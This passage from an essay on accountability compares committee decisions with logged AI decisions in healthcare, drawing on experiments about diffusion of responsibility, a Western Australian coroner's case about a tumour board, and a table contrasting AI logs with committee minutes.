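A poor record is only one possible weakness of committees. People may also behave worse when they share a decision. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with 252 people, mostly students. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to receive €10 and have a mouse killed, or to receive nothing and save it. The other 128 faced the same choice in groups of eight, but if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. The share who took the money was 46.0% among those who decided alone and 58.6% in the groups. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, as participants learned afterwards.)

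The result held when people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Among people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. When the choice was repeated, the share rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but barely changed among people who decided alone. In both experiments, people were more likely to take the money if they thought their choice was unlikely to make a difference.

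Every mouse in the groups died, mostly because all eight members had to refuse the money to save the mice. If group members had behaved exactly like the people who decided alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1%. Sharing the decision increased the proportion of people who took the money from 46.0% to 58.6%.

Most committees instead require a majority to pass a proposal, so no member can cause or prevent harm alone. Members may still have reason to think their votes hardly matter. In a committee of five, a member's vote is decisive only if the other four split evenly. If each of the four has an independent 90% chance of supporting a threshold of 25%, this happens about 5% of the time.

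The choices in the mouse experiment were also secret. Participants collected their payments in sealed envelopes, so neither the other participants nor the staff handing out the envelopes knew who had taken the money. A committee that records votes by name removes this secrecy, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect would remain without it.

People may also join groups partly to protect themselves from regret. In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, El Zein and Bahrami (2020) ran two online experiments with 125 and 496 people. In each of 48 rounds, participants chose whether to decide alone or vote with four others, then picked one of two lotteries and saw the results of both. After a bad result alone, they were more likely to join the group for the next round. Their choices depended less on the lotteries' average values and on how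 much they might regret the result when they voted in the group than when they decided alone.

El Zein and Bahrami infer that sharing a decision relieves people of responsibility, but they did not measure how responsible participants felt. Participants also left the group more often after a bad group result, so part of the pattern may be a tendency to try something else after losing. About half the participants almost always chose the same option, either deciding alone or deciding in the group. The other members' votes came from earlier participants, so there was no discussion, and the stakes were a bonus of about a dollar or a pound. The experiments give stronger evidence that people choose less carefully in groups than they do that people join groups to avoid blame.

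### What committee members can explain

A forum can question a committee's members, an advantage that neither minutes nor logs provide. A death in Western Australia shows how useful this can be. According to the WA Department of Health's *From Death We Learn 2021* (2022), two boards at one hospital discussed a 73-year-old man who had cancer in his mouth and lung. They planned surgery for the mouth cancer, then radiotherapy and chemotherapy for the lung cancer, then radiotherapy for the mouth. Doctors gave him the wrong chemotherapy during the lung treatment, and nobody referred him for radiotherapy to his mouth.

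The lung cancer board's electronic referral mentioned both of the patient's cancers but did not specify which one the board wanted treated. When the chemotherapy doctors learned the dates of his radiotherapy, they assumed it was for the mouth cancer and chose a drug to match. A complete log would have correctly recorded the referral, the dates and the drug, but not this assumption. An investigator could have suspected it from the choice of drug, but would have needed the doctors to confirm it.

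The inquest also exposed poor minute-taking, a job that commonly fell to the most junior doctor. The coroner found that the resulting treatment plans were "not as comprehensive or as accurate as might be desirable", according to the medical news site the limbic. The errors did not change the patient's eventual outcome. The coroner recommended that an experienced clinician write or check the minutes, and that the referral form include a field for a reason. The hospital made that field compulsory, which is a stronger action than reminding doctors to be clear.

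Questioning has limits too. The inquest did not fully explain why nobody had arranged the radiotherapy for the man's mouth. Witnesses forget, and they may sincerely give reasons they constructed afterwards. In the United States, peer-review privilege may keep some committee discussions from a patient's family. But a forum can ask several committee members the same question separately and compare their answers with each other and with the minutes.

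An investigator can also ask a language model why it gave some advice. Unless the developer supplies another record, the model's only information about the earlier decision comes from the log, so its answer is a new interpretation of the log rather than a memory of the decision.

Committee members can also face consequences. An employer can remove them from the committee, a professional body can suspend their licences, and a court can order them to pay damages. A hospital can withdraw an AI tool, which may protect later patients, but this does not hold anyone to account for choosing it. Accountability requires a forum that can impose consequences on the people who built, bought or supervised the tool.

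### The committee behind the AI system

Comparing AI with committees is misleading when a committee is responsible for the AI system. In the sepsis case, a committee chose the tool and its threshold, and someone decided to send the alerts to nurses and set the number of patients per nurse. The tool would log 2,880 scores a day on a ward with 30 patients, but a reader could not tell from them why people made these decisions.

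A hospital that replaces case-by-case discussion with an AI tool still depends on a committee's judgement, but the committee makes that judgement earlier and it affects many more people. An AI log may therefore cover only the last stage of a committee decision.

This makes the committee's minutes more important. A badly chosen threshold affects every patient until someone changes it, whereas a tumour board that makes a mistake about one patient may do better with the next. Good minutes also take less work in this case, because a hospital needs only one careful record of why it adopted a tool and another each time it changes the settings. The Ohio boards would have had to write 991 notes.

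Responsibility can also weaken along the chain from vendor to committee to nurse. In another version of the charity experiment, Falk and colleagues had 240 people decide one after another, each knowing what the earlier members of their group had chosen. While the donation was still intact, 32% took the money, compared with 95% once someone had cancelled it. That increase is understandable, since refusing could no longer save the donation. With an AI system, people may wrongly believe that their refusal would make no difference either. A committee may assume that the vendor has settled whether the tool is safe, and a nurse may assume that the committee has.

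Recording committee meetings could provide many of the benefits of a log. The six Ohio boards already met by video, so recording them would have been technically easy. But members might then speak less freely, as pilots might if their employers could use cockpit recordings against them. Riner and colleagues note that doctors may be uneasy about documenting a board's advice when they recommend something different. A reasonable compromise would be minutes that list each member's final view and main reason, without a transcript of the discussion.

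### A direct comparison

Riner and colleagues audited committee notes without comparing them with AI logs, and neither Falk and colleagues nor El Zein and Bahrami included an AI system, so none of these studies directly compares logged AI decisions with committee decisions. Researchers could make that comparison by choosing harmful decisions whose causes they already know and giving different groups of investigators an AI log, ordinary minutes, or minutes with votes and reasons. They could then count how often each group identified the right people and reasons, with and without a chance to question witnesses.

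Until someone runs such a test, the comparison has to combine separate pieces of evidence. The entries for a committee with recorded votes and reasons are the least certain, because they describe what such records would make possible rather than measured results.

| Question | Logged AI decision | Ordinary committee | Committee with recorded votes and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Usually precise, if the log is complete | Often only the recommendation, and sometimes no note | The decision and the steps leading to it, if someone checks the minutes |
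| Who contributed? | The person who signed off, but often not those who chose the tool and its settings | Often unclear, with silence open to dispute | Named members, including those who dissented or abstained |
| What were the reasons? | Inputs and scores, and perhaps a trace that omits the real reasons | Mostly in members' memories | Each member's stated reasons, which may be incomplete or self-serving |
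| Whom can a forum question? | The people around the system, with reruns as further evidence | Members, if it can identify them | Members, whose answers it can compare with the minutes |
| Who can face consequences? | The developer, the organisation using the system and its staff | The institution, and any members whose part is clear | The institution and each member, according to their contribution |
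| Could someone secretly change the record? | Hard if an outside party holds the latest hash, otherwise often easy | Often easy | Harder if members approve the minutes and keep copies |
| Can reviewers compare many cases? | Easily, if they can link the log to outcomes | Slowly, especially on paper | Yes, if the minutes follow a common format |
| What is the main danger? | Blame settles on the last person in the log | Nobody answers for the decision | Members become less candid |
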